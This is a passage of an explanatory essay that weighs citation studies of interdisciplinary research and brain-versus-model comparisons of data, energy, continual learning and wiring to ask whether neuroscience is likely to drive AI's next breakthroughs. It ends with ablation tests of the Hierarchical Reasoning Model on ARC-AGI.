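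Tom Hope and his colleagues addressed the difficulty that Gick and Holyoak had found. Their 2017 program separates a product's purpose from its mechanism, then searches for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. Such a search could match the general's story with the doctor's, although the two share few words.

Language models can now read papers and propose connections between them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used its Robin system to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Researchers then tested it on retinal cells, with encouraging results.

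The same year, Google's AI co-scientist suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its suggestion matched an unpublished finding by researchers at Imperial College London. But the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer, so it had much less to work out than Swanson did.

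## Do ideas from distant fields produce more breakthroughs?

Darwin, Maxwell and Shannon all succeeded with ideas from another field. Researchers have used citation databases to study how often such borrowing succeeds, but their findings seem to conflict. Papers that combine distant sources are more likely than others to become highly cited, yet researchers who move far from their own earlier work tend to write less successful papers.

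### One unusual pair in a familiar list

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined 17.9 million papers from every field of science. It tested whether each pair of journals in a paper's reference list appeared together across papers more or less often than chance would predict.

Two popular journals will often appear in the same list even if they have little to do with each other. To allow for this, the researchers had a computer shuffle the citations in the whole database. Each paper kept its number of references and the number of times others cited it, but which paper cited which became random. They then gave each pair of journals a score:

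z = (real count − average shuffled count) / (standard deviation of the shuffled counts)

If papers cite two journals together 40 times in a year, while the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the pair scores −4 and is an atypical combination. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Most papers are very conventional by this measure. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% had a median score below zero. Uzzi and colleagues sorted papers by whether their median score was in the upper half, and by whether at least a tenth of their pairs were atypical. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication.

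| Median of the paper's pairs | At least a tenth atypical | Fewer atypical |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | 9.11% were hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were therefore mostly conventional, with a small unusual part. The pattern also appeared in other decades and in separate analyses of 243 fields. Larger teams wrote more hits and used more atypical pairs, but the pairs were associated with more citations at every team size. The main weakness, as with other citation counts, is that citing a distant journal doesn't prove that a paper took an idea from it.

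### Novel papers are riskier and slower

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter test. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. Of about a million articles published in 2001, 11% cited such a pair. The researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel and tracked citations to those articles for 14 years.

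Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% for citations than papers with no new pairs, after controlling for field, international collaboration and the numbers of references and authors. A 40% increase in odds raises a 1% chance to only about 1.4%. Citation counts also varied 15% more among highly novel papers.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. For moderately novel papers, the advantage took at least nine years to appear. The advantage came mostly from citations in other fields, and novel papers tended to appear in less prominent journals. A funder who judged them after two or three years would probably underrate them.

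This delay gives some support to the argument that recent neuroscience has not had time to influence AI. But it is much shorter than the fifty years that convolutional networks took. A study that follows papers for 14 years could not detect a delay that long.

### Outsiders who bring an answer

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) separately measures what a paper is about, using its keywords, and which fields it draws on, using the journals it cites. The study covers about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

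Their model predicts which combinations researchers will publish next. It estimates how strongly each keyword or journal belongs to each of several fields. Suppose there are two fields, and keyword A belongs to them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, B with 0.8 and 0.2, and C with 0.1 and 0.9. The chance that A and B belong to the same field is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while for A and C it is 0.18. The model multiplies this chance by each keyword's popularity. A paper is surprising if the model gives its combination a low probability.

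Biomedical papers that cited the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10% for citations. Papers with the most surprising mix of keywords were twice as likely, and papers that were surprising in both ways were about five times as likely. One paper with unusual sources but ordinary keywords described a program for searching DNA and protein databases, an example of computing helping biology. It became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

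Shi and Evans then asked who writes surprising papers. Teams with varied backgrounds did somewhat better than others, but the best predictor was what the two researchers call an expedition, in which scientists from one field publish in a distant field's journal. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Expeditions made no significant difference for patents.

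Problem-solving contests provide evidence that does not depend on citations. Firms post research problems on InnoCentive, often ones their own scientists have failed to solve, and anyone can compete for a cash prize, which averaged about $30,000 in the company's early years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems posted in that period. In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by about 3%, after controlling for hours worked and familiarity with similar problems. The effect is small, the sample included only 39 winners, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded people who had worked in teams.

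More than 70% of the winners said they built on solutions that they or others had already developed. They also chose which problems to attempt, so many of them probably entered because they already had most of an answer. Their success is weak evidence of what would happen if a funder sent scientists into an unfamiliar field to look for an answer.

### The penalty for moving

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move from their own earlier work. They counted how often a researcher's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists:

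pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists of counts. The top of the fraction is the sum of their item-by-item products, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares in u. Suppose the earlier papers cite three journals 3, 4 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 0, 4 and 3 times. The top is 16 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the pivot size is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. A researcher who had previously modelled crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19.

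For papers published in 2010, the estimated chance of reaching the top 5% for citations fell from about 9% at a pivot size of 0 to about 2% at a pivot size of 1. Switching to a new broad field was associated with a roughly 40% lower chance of a highly cited paper. The relationship was negative in 93.5% of the 153 fields tested. It also held for large and small teams, young and old researchers, and work with and without grants.

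One possible explanation is that less successful researchers move more. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same person:

| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit as pivot size goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| By any author | 7.5 percentage points |
| By the same author | 4.1 |
| By the same author, in the same journal | 3.1 |

Differences between people account for almost half of the penalty. The rest could still have another cause, such as researchers moving when their old topic has run out of good problems.

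Retractions are closer to an experiment, because they give people who were building on the retracted paper a reason to change direction. Hill and colleagues compared researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 more than the second group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points more.

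If the move caused the whole fall, a full pivot would cause a drop of about 19 percentage points, more than four times the estimate from comparing an author's own papers. That seems too large. A retraction probably harms these researchers in other ways, such as by discrediting work they had half finished. It also pushes people out of a topic, whereas somebody who borrows an idea usually has a reason to want it. The experiment makes it more plausible that moving does harm, but it is a poor guide to how much.

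An anonymous reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty they found. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields and still found a penalty.

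### Importing an idea without moving

Uzzi's group compared the sources cited within a paper, while Hill's group compared a paper with its author's earlier papers. A researcher can combine distant sources while staying close to their earlier research. Fukushima, for example, brought Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into network research he was already pursuing. A physiologist who took up AI and cited only AI papers would make a large pivot but have a conventional reference list.

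When Hill and colleagues included both measures in one analysis, the pivot penalty hardly changed, and papers with more atypical pairs still did better. This is the best evidence that the two results are compatible.

Shi and Evans's findings on expeditions are harder to reconcile with the pivot penalty, because publishing for a distant audience seems much like moving into a new field. The findings may differ because expeditions are measured by the distance to the new journal, while pivots are measured by how much researchers change their sources. Expeditions therefore include researchers who apply their usual methods and sources to another field's problem. The InnoCentive winners fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference. The periods also differ. Shi and Evans looked at the success of papers published up to 2000, and Hill and colleagues found that the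 penalty had grown over time in most fields.

Another common explanation, that distant ideas produce more hits but a lower average, can't account for the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues measured hits, not averages. Papers with small pivots were between three and seven times as likely as papers with large ones to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. More hits with a lower average is possible in principle. Suppose that one of 100 ordinary papers gets 200 citations and the others get 20 each, while two of 100 unusual papers get 200 each and the others get 10. The unusual papers have twice as many hits but average only 13.8 citations, compared with 21.8. The greater variation that Wang and colleagues found is consistent with that pattern.

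### Hits, breakthroughs and missing failures

Hits in these studies are far more common than breakthroughs. The top 5% of 17.9 million papers is about 900,000 papers, and few of them can be work that a large part of a field depends on. The results differ when success is measured by prizes, which are also an imperfect measure. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers had surprising content but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average. They think prize committees undervalue work that crosses disciplines. Another possible explanation is that work drawing on distant fields is cited often because more kinds of researchers can use it, but is not unusually likely to change a field.

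The citation studies include only published papers, so they too miss many failures. If researchers abandon distant ideas more often than nearby ones, or journals reject more papers about them, distant ideas could have a higher success rate among published papers but a lower one among all attempts. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not test rejected papers. The InnoCentive data are valuable partly because they include losing solutions.

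Some researchers use the disruption index to distinguish papers that replace earlier work from papers that extend it:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If these are 6, 2 and 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average index had fallen for decades for both papers and patents. If science is becoming less disruptive, that might be a reason to look for ideas in more distant fields.

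The decline in disruptiveness may not be real. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points out that a paper with no recorded references scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. A charting error had hidden 972,161 papers with that score. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references, but when the researchers checked a sample of such papers, 93% had references in the original document. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers, though patents still showed a smaller decline. Old records are more often incomplete, so the falling average mostly reflected better record-keeping.

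*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) criticises the index because citation habits have changed. When papers have longer reference lists, more later papers will cite at least one of those references, which increases B and R in the formula and lowers the score even if the research is just as original. The index is therefore not yet a reliable substitute for counting citations.

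### Do AI tools make scientists range more widely?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. *Nature* published the final version in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But on a map of topics, a sample of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less ground than an equal-sized sample of papers that did not. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less. The AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data.

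*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, although the size of the benefit depended on how they used it. Individual papers can be more novel even as their field narrows. A biologist who cites a paper on neural networks beside papers on proteins has an unusual reference list, so her paper may count as novel. But if thousands of biologists do the same with the same few databases, biology as a whole covers fewer topics.

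Both results are correlations, and most of Hao and colleagues' data predate large language models. A model that can explain an unfamiliar field might make that field easier to work in, but comparing papers that did and didn't use older AI tools can't show whether it does.

### Biology and AI are one pair

If ideas from distant fields do produce more breakthroughs, that applies to geology, law and economics as much as to biology. These studies might encourage AI researchers to read outside their field, but they give no reason to choose neuroscience over another distant subject.

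Neuroscience may not count as distant from AI. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, only 40% of pairs of journals from different disciplines were atypical in the 1990s, because researchers in many disciplines have long worked together. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, where combining physics with chemistry or engineering is no longer new. AI researchers have cited work on neurons since the field began, so a NeuroAI paper could easily have a conventional reference list. A less familiar part of biology, such as plant physiology or the study of slime moulds, would more likely count as an unusual source.

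Averages also hide large differences between fields. Information Matters describes a study in which interdisciplinary papers generally received more citations over a decade, but not in physics and chemistry. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* mentions earlier research on Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics.

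This evidence is especially hard to apply to AI. Shi and Evans studied biomedicine, physics and patents, and Hao and colleagues deliberately left out computer science. Hill and colleagues included it and found the usual penalty for pivoting in its larger branches, but a slight benefit in three small ones, including distributed computing and computer hardware. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and databases often treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who never changes topic can appear to have pivoted.

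For a funder who has already decided to back biology, the evidence favours an AI group that borrows one mechanism for a problem it already understands over a neuroscientist who retrains as an AI researcher. The group's work would resemble the most successful papers in the data from Uzzi and colleagues, while the neuroscientist is more likely to face the pivot penalty. Publishing an unsolved AI problem with a prize may cost even less, and it would let biologists, or anyone else, decide whether they already know the answer.

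## What might the brain still have to teach AI?

People who expect brains to supply AI's next breakthrough usually point out that humans learn from far less data than current models, use far less power, and keep learning all their lives. The usual figures exaggerate the gaps in data and power, and a gap doesn't prove that studying brains is the way to close it.

### A hundred million words

A child hears very roughly a hundred million words by adolescence. Leading American companies no longer publish how much text they train their models on, but in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so

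36 trillion × 0.75 / 100 million = 270,000

The model read about 270,000 words for every word the child heard. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the start-up Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. A second start-up, Core Automation, wants to build models that need 100 times less data. Even with that large improvement, a model would still read about 2,700 words for every word the child heard.

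But children also learn from what they see, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has pointed out how much data comes in through the eyes. If each of the roughly two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes. Qwen3's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to 144 trillion. Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to talk, so sight can't explain the whole difference.

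The model also learns much more than the child, including over a hundred languages. Once trained, it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and it is fairer to compare this with how an educated adult learns. Developers had little reason to train on less text while text was plentiful. Kaplan's group found in 2020 that larger networks also tend to learn more from each example, and a brain has perhaps a hundred times as many connections as a model with a trillion weights. Some of the gap might therefore close as models grow.

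Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the image recognition network of 2012 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks there is a more fundamental problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student, who does well after only 100 hours of practice, will probably have the better career.

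### Twenty watts

A brain uses about 20 watts. The table shows how long a brain could run on some amounts of energy used by AI.

| Use of energy | Amount | Running time for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| A typical text answer from Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds |
| Training GPT-3, 2020 | Over 1,000 megawatt-hours | Over 5,700 years |
| Training Grok 4, 2025 | About 310,000 megawatt-hours | About 1.8 million years |

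Google published the figure for Gemini, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the one for Grok 4. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) gives the figure for GPT-3 and contrasts it with the brain's 20 watts.

Training Grok 4 took as much energy as 88,000 brains use in their first twenty years. However, developers can train a model once and copy it, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If such a model gave a trillion answers, training would add about 0.31 watt-hours to the energy used for each. A short answer would then take less energy in total than a brain uses in two minutes, and a person would often need longer than that to write it. The brain's 20 watts also exclude the rest of the body, which uses several times as much, and the energy that evolution used. But an AI agent that works for hours may use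 hundreds of times as much energy as a short answer.

The start-up Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Such a card draws roughly 600 or 700 watts, so the claim seems to compare only power, not how much work each does. One card can serve many people at once.

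There are still good reasons to think brains can teach AI something about energy. Zador and colleagues explain in a 2022 paper that a typical cell in the cortex may fire less than once a second, and that a cell uses much more energy when it fires than when it is silent. Many current AI models make a similar saving by using only a small part of their weights for each token. Google reported that it had cut the energy used for a typical Gemini answer by a factor of 33 in one year. Ordinary engineering can therefore deliver savings of the size Flourish hopes for, which is more than a factor of ten, without any new neuroscience.

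### Learning without forgetting

People learn a new job by doing it, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after its release. If developers simply kept training the model on new material, it would lose some of what it had learned before.

A neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 0.5. It has learned to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. Now it trains on a new task, which is to answer 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training lowers w₁ to 0. This solves the new task, but the network's answer to the old one falls from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the new examples pushes w₂ up to 1. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to small numbers,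 and found that it lost nearly all of this ability when they taught it to add two.

Mixing old examples with new ones solves the problem in this small network, and brains may do something like it. In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly enough to keep its older knowledge. Developers also mix old data into new training, but they lack an efficient and reliable way to do this for each copy of a model as it works.

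Many AI agents get by without continual learning by writing notes to themselves in files and reading them later. This helps them remember facts and instructions, but is a poor way to acquire a skill. Sutskever thinks the difference is fundamental. By his account, people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead, so he imagines a superintelligent system as an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job, rather than a mind that already knows them all. Companies do have a reason to prefer a fixed model, because they can test it before release and know it will stay the same.

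### How much did evolution leave to learn?

The main objection to comparing a child with a model is that the child doesn't start from nothing. Its brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that could see, move and learn, so a fair count of the child's training data might include all of that evolution.

Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for how quickly people learn to see and move. LeCun has argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He doesn't accept the same explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. If people also learn those quickly, he reasons, they probably have a better way of learning.

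That reply isn't decisive. In 2022 Zador and colleagues quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed abstract thought works only because much older skills in perceiving and moving support it. If he was right, a student learning algebra uses abilities that evolution provided, even though none of her ancestors needed algebra.

Anthony Zador put a limit on how much evolution can have provided in a 2019 argument about what he calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

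10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. (The genome of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections can hold its full wiring.) The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks this bottleneck favours rules that work in many situations. In 2024 he and his colleagues had a small network generate the weights of a much larger one, and the larger network could perform well before any training of its own.

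The genome is too small to support the strongest version of the objection, that a baby is born with something like a fully trained model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up more than 1,300 times as much space as the genome. But a short set of rules can still be very hard to find. Sutskever suggests that evolution may have given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible".

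This may be the best argument for studying brains. Engineers can't repeat half a billion years of evolution, but its result is short enough to copy if somebody can identify it. Zador's calculation doesn't show whether the useful part is the brain's layout, its way of learning, or something else.

### A reward system that knows about spiders

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind, thinks the useful part of the brain for AI is its built-in system of rewards. He explained why to Patel in December 2025, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers mostly train models towards mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token, but he suspects that the brain evolved many specific goals, which switch on in different regions at different ages and act as a curriculum.

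Much of this comes from Steve Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem has innate reactions and its own crude senses.

It is hard to explain how genes can make people care about things that the genome could not specify in advance. Marblestone gives the example of a spider. An innate circuit makes a person flinch at anything small and dark that scuttles towards them. Another group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. These cells get their information from the cortex, which has a general concept of spiders, so they soon respond to the word "spider" as well. The genome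 specified only the crude detector and the predictor, but the person now fears spiders in general. Marblestone thinks people may come to care about friendship and status in the same way. This could explain why he would be ashamed if LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly, even though his genes contain no information about LeCun.

The proposal fits the genomic bottleneck, because a list of rewards takes up little space in the genome. Patel compares it to a thousand lines of code. As evidence, Marblestone cites recent surveys of the mouse brain that found many more unusual cell types in the older regions than in the cortex. This difference would be expected if genes wire each reward individually and the cortex repeats one general design. But the older regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could explain much of the variety.

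Rewards might also help developers train language models, which often learn only from the grade for a finished answer. Sutskever points out that a value function, like the one in temporal-difference learning, could signal that a model's approach was wrong before it finished the answer. He thinks emotions may do this for people, and describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still did well on tests but took hours to choose his socks. However, Sutskever expects a value function only to speed up training, and says models could learn the same things without one.

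Marblestone himself has doubts. He hasn't worked on AI since language models took off, and he points out that these models learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it. He says Byrnes worries that a system may need far fewer innate rewards to be clever than to be kind. If so, the brain's rewards would be more useful for making AI safe than for making it capable.

### An artificial beaver

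Marblestone also co-wrote the 2022 NeuroAI paper with LeCun, Zador and 24 others. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which a robotic or simulated animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and move on to fish, rodents and primates, using recordings of each species' behaviour, body and brain.

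They argue that most of the work of building general intelligence lies in reproducing the skills all animals share, and that the step from there to human intelligence is comparatively small. Language models have since become very good at mathematics and programming without first mastering anything a beaver can do. The argument still applies to robots, which remain much clumsier than animals. But a company could pass the beaver test by training a large network on videos and simulated practice, without learning anything from neuroscience, so passing it wouldn't show that studying the brain had been the right approach.

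The paper says that exchanges between the two fields have become "far less common than in the past". It describes this as a missed opportunity and recommends training researchers in both fields, though critics can take the decline as a sign that AI needs the brain less and less. The paper suggests that Hubel and Wiesel's findings would have led to a useful technology sooner if more people had been trained in both. That may be part of the reason for the delay, but convolutional networks also needed faster processors and more data.

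Sutskever isn't arguing for this programme, although he told Patel that "correct inspiration from the brain" guides his research, together with beauty, simplicity and elegance. His examples were the artificial neuron, learning from experience, and the idea of representing a concept by activity across many units. All are decades old, and none requires a new experiment. He cares about judging which features of the brain are fundamental, and he thinks its neurons matter and its folds probably don't. He also treats human learning as proof that better learning is possible, which is a reason to look for better methods but doesn't show how to find them.

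The brain could be harder to match if each neuron does more computing than people think. A study described in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) found that single human neurons are more powerful computing devices than those of rodents. If a neuron can compute as much as a small network, some of the brain's advantage may come from computing power rather than a principle that engineers could borrow.

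### Three bets

Three organisations have committed large sums to closing these gaps.

| Organisation | Money | Main aim | What it wants from the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera | Over $1 billion over ten years | Planning, continual learning and safer AI | Principles from its own neuroscience programme |
| Flourish | $500 million | Much lower energy use | Designs based on the wiring of real neurons |
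| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learning from much less data | Inspiration, without a commitment to copy it |

Astera is a research institute funded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In February 2026, McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George would leave Google DeepMind to run Astera's AI research. George will work with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who leads a parallel programme on how the brain produces perception and thought. His earlier company, Vicarious, became known for a vision program that could read distorted letters in CAPTCHAs after relatively little training.

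McCaleb expects transformers to keep improving, but thinks companies have put so much money into them that they are neglecting alternatives. A neglected approach can be worth funding even if it will probably fail, so his argument doesn't require biology to be the most likely source of the next breakthrough. It would also justify spending on neglected ideas from physics or mathematics. Astera's *Neuro-AI* adds that Astera's researchers don't have to make a profit or publish, and that they will measure progress on tasks where people still beat the best AI.

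The company Flourish believes that AI wastes energy because of how its models are designed, and that better chips alone won't fix this. Its co-founder Thomas Reardon wants to turn principles from maps of real neurons into new software, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. The company is setting up its own laboratory with electron microscopes, and Deutscher reports that it expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

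Flapping Airplanes, which raised funding in January 2026, needs the least from neuroscientists. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* describes the lab as inspired by biology's data efficiency, while TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* presents its founders as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. The founders are considering new training goals and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. If they succeed with a method from mathematics, it would be odd to credit biology with the breakthrough.

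None of the three appears to have published a system that closes any of the gaps. NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes* describes the lab as still secretive about its research directions. The bets are less independent than they look, because Alphabet's investment arm, GV, backed both Flourish and Flapping Airplanes.

### Would a complete wiring diagram help?

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest connectome so far, which includes about 167,000 neurons and covers the whole brain and nervous system of a male fruit fly.

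Patel raised the objection with Marblestone that researchers can already read every weight in a language model but still can't fully explain why it is intelligent. A brain map gives them even less information, because it doesn't show the cells' activity or how connections change with learning. Biologists have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons since 1986 but still can't use it to fully predict the worm's behaviour.

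Marblestone replied that nobody needs to trace how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge. People understand a language model, in one useful sense, when they know its design, its training goal and its learning rule. He wants the same kind of description of the brain, and thinks a connectome would help researchers choose between theories. It could show, for example, whether the cortex connects to its visual and auditory areas in the same way, or how many kinds of reward signal there are. This is reasonable, but it means a connectome is useful mainly to people who already have theories to test, much as Gershman argued about recordings.

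The fly map has also made a more direct test possible. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) built an artificial network with the fly's wiring, but trained a new weight for each of the 25.6 million links instead of using the strengths of the real connections. For comparison, they shuffled the wiring while keeping the number of incoming and outgoing links the same for every neuron.

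| Task | Fly wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers with a sum of up to 100 | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Matching descriptions to the order of two touches or movements | 61.6% | 44.2% |

Guessing would score about 17% on the second task. Flies don't do arithmetic, so their wiring seems to have some property that helps with learning in general. But the researchers compared it with scrambled versions of itself, so the result doesn't show that it could compete with a good modern design. They also cite earlier studies in which biological wiring had little or no advantage over random wiring. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, also from October 2026, adapts the fly's visual wiring to ordinary image recognition.

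The useful property of the fly's wiring may be simple. About 30% of its links have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the shuffled networks. Cho and colleagues suggest testing shuffled networks that keep these two-way links. If those did as well as the fly's network, engineers could use two-way links without copying the full wiring map, and a connectome would have supplied a general idea.

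Studying flies is unlikely to explain how people learn so much from so little, and maps of larger brains are expensive. Marblestone cites an estimate that the first complete map of a mouse brain would cost several billion dollars, which his colleagues hope to reduce to tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. He thinks a well-funded effort could map several mammals' brains, and the steering regions of a human one, within about ten years. He says the maps would come too late to matter much if AI transforms the world before then.

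## Do recent brain-inspired designs beat ordinary ones?

The paper on the network built from the fly's wiring compared it with shuffled copies, a control that many brain-inspired AI papers lack. Testing whether such a design beats an ordinary one would also require an ordinary rival trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The rival would need equally careful tuning, because a badly chosen learning rate can easily hide a difference of several points. A fair test also includes an ablation, which means removing one part and training again. If a design does just as well without the part that came from biology, that part doesn't explain its success.

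Few papers meet all these conditions. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is the most useful case because several other groups have since analyzed its components.

### A slow module and a fast one

The Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released HRM in June 2025. Areas of the cortex that handle raw sensation work quickly, while areas involved in planning combine information over longer periods. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, imitate this with two small transformers of identical design, one fast and one slow:

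z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle, z_L is the state of the fast module and z_H is the state of the slow one, from which the program reads its answer. In the main experiments, the modules ran in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. An outer loop repeats these six steps for up to 16 rounds, each starting from the states the previous round reached. During training, the program compares its answer with the right one after every round and adjusts its weights. Each module has four layers, so a full run passes through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers.

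HRM became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM has about 27 million weights and solved 40.3% of the first version of the test, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini solved 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varies in:

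PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in three directions, the result is 9/3 = 3, and if the amounts are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66 ≈ 1.5. The result was 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for its fast one, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference between its modules, so the difference came from training. The similarity to the mouse cortex doesn't show that this difference helps HRM solve puzzles, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

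### What drove the score

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles in August 2025. HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also describes tests on the public puzzles in which its researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the score |
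|---|---|
| One ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| One round of the outer loop instead of two | Falls by 13 points |
| One round of the outer loop instead of eight | Falls by half |
| Training only on examples from the test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The researchers had not tuned the ordinary transformer, and it used less computation than HRM, so even the 5-point difference may overstate the value of the two modules. The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds did over 15 points better than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

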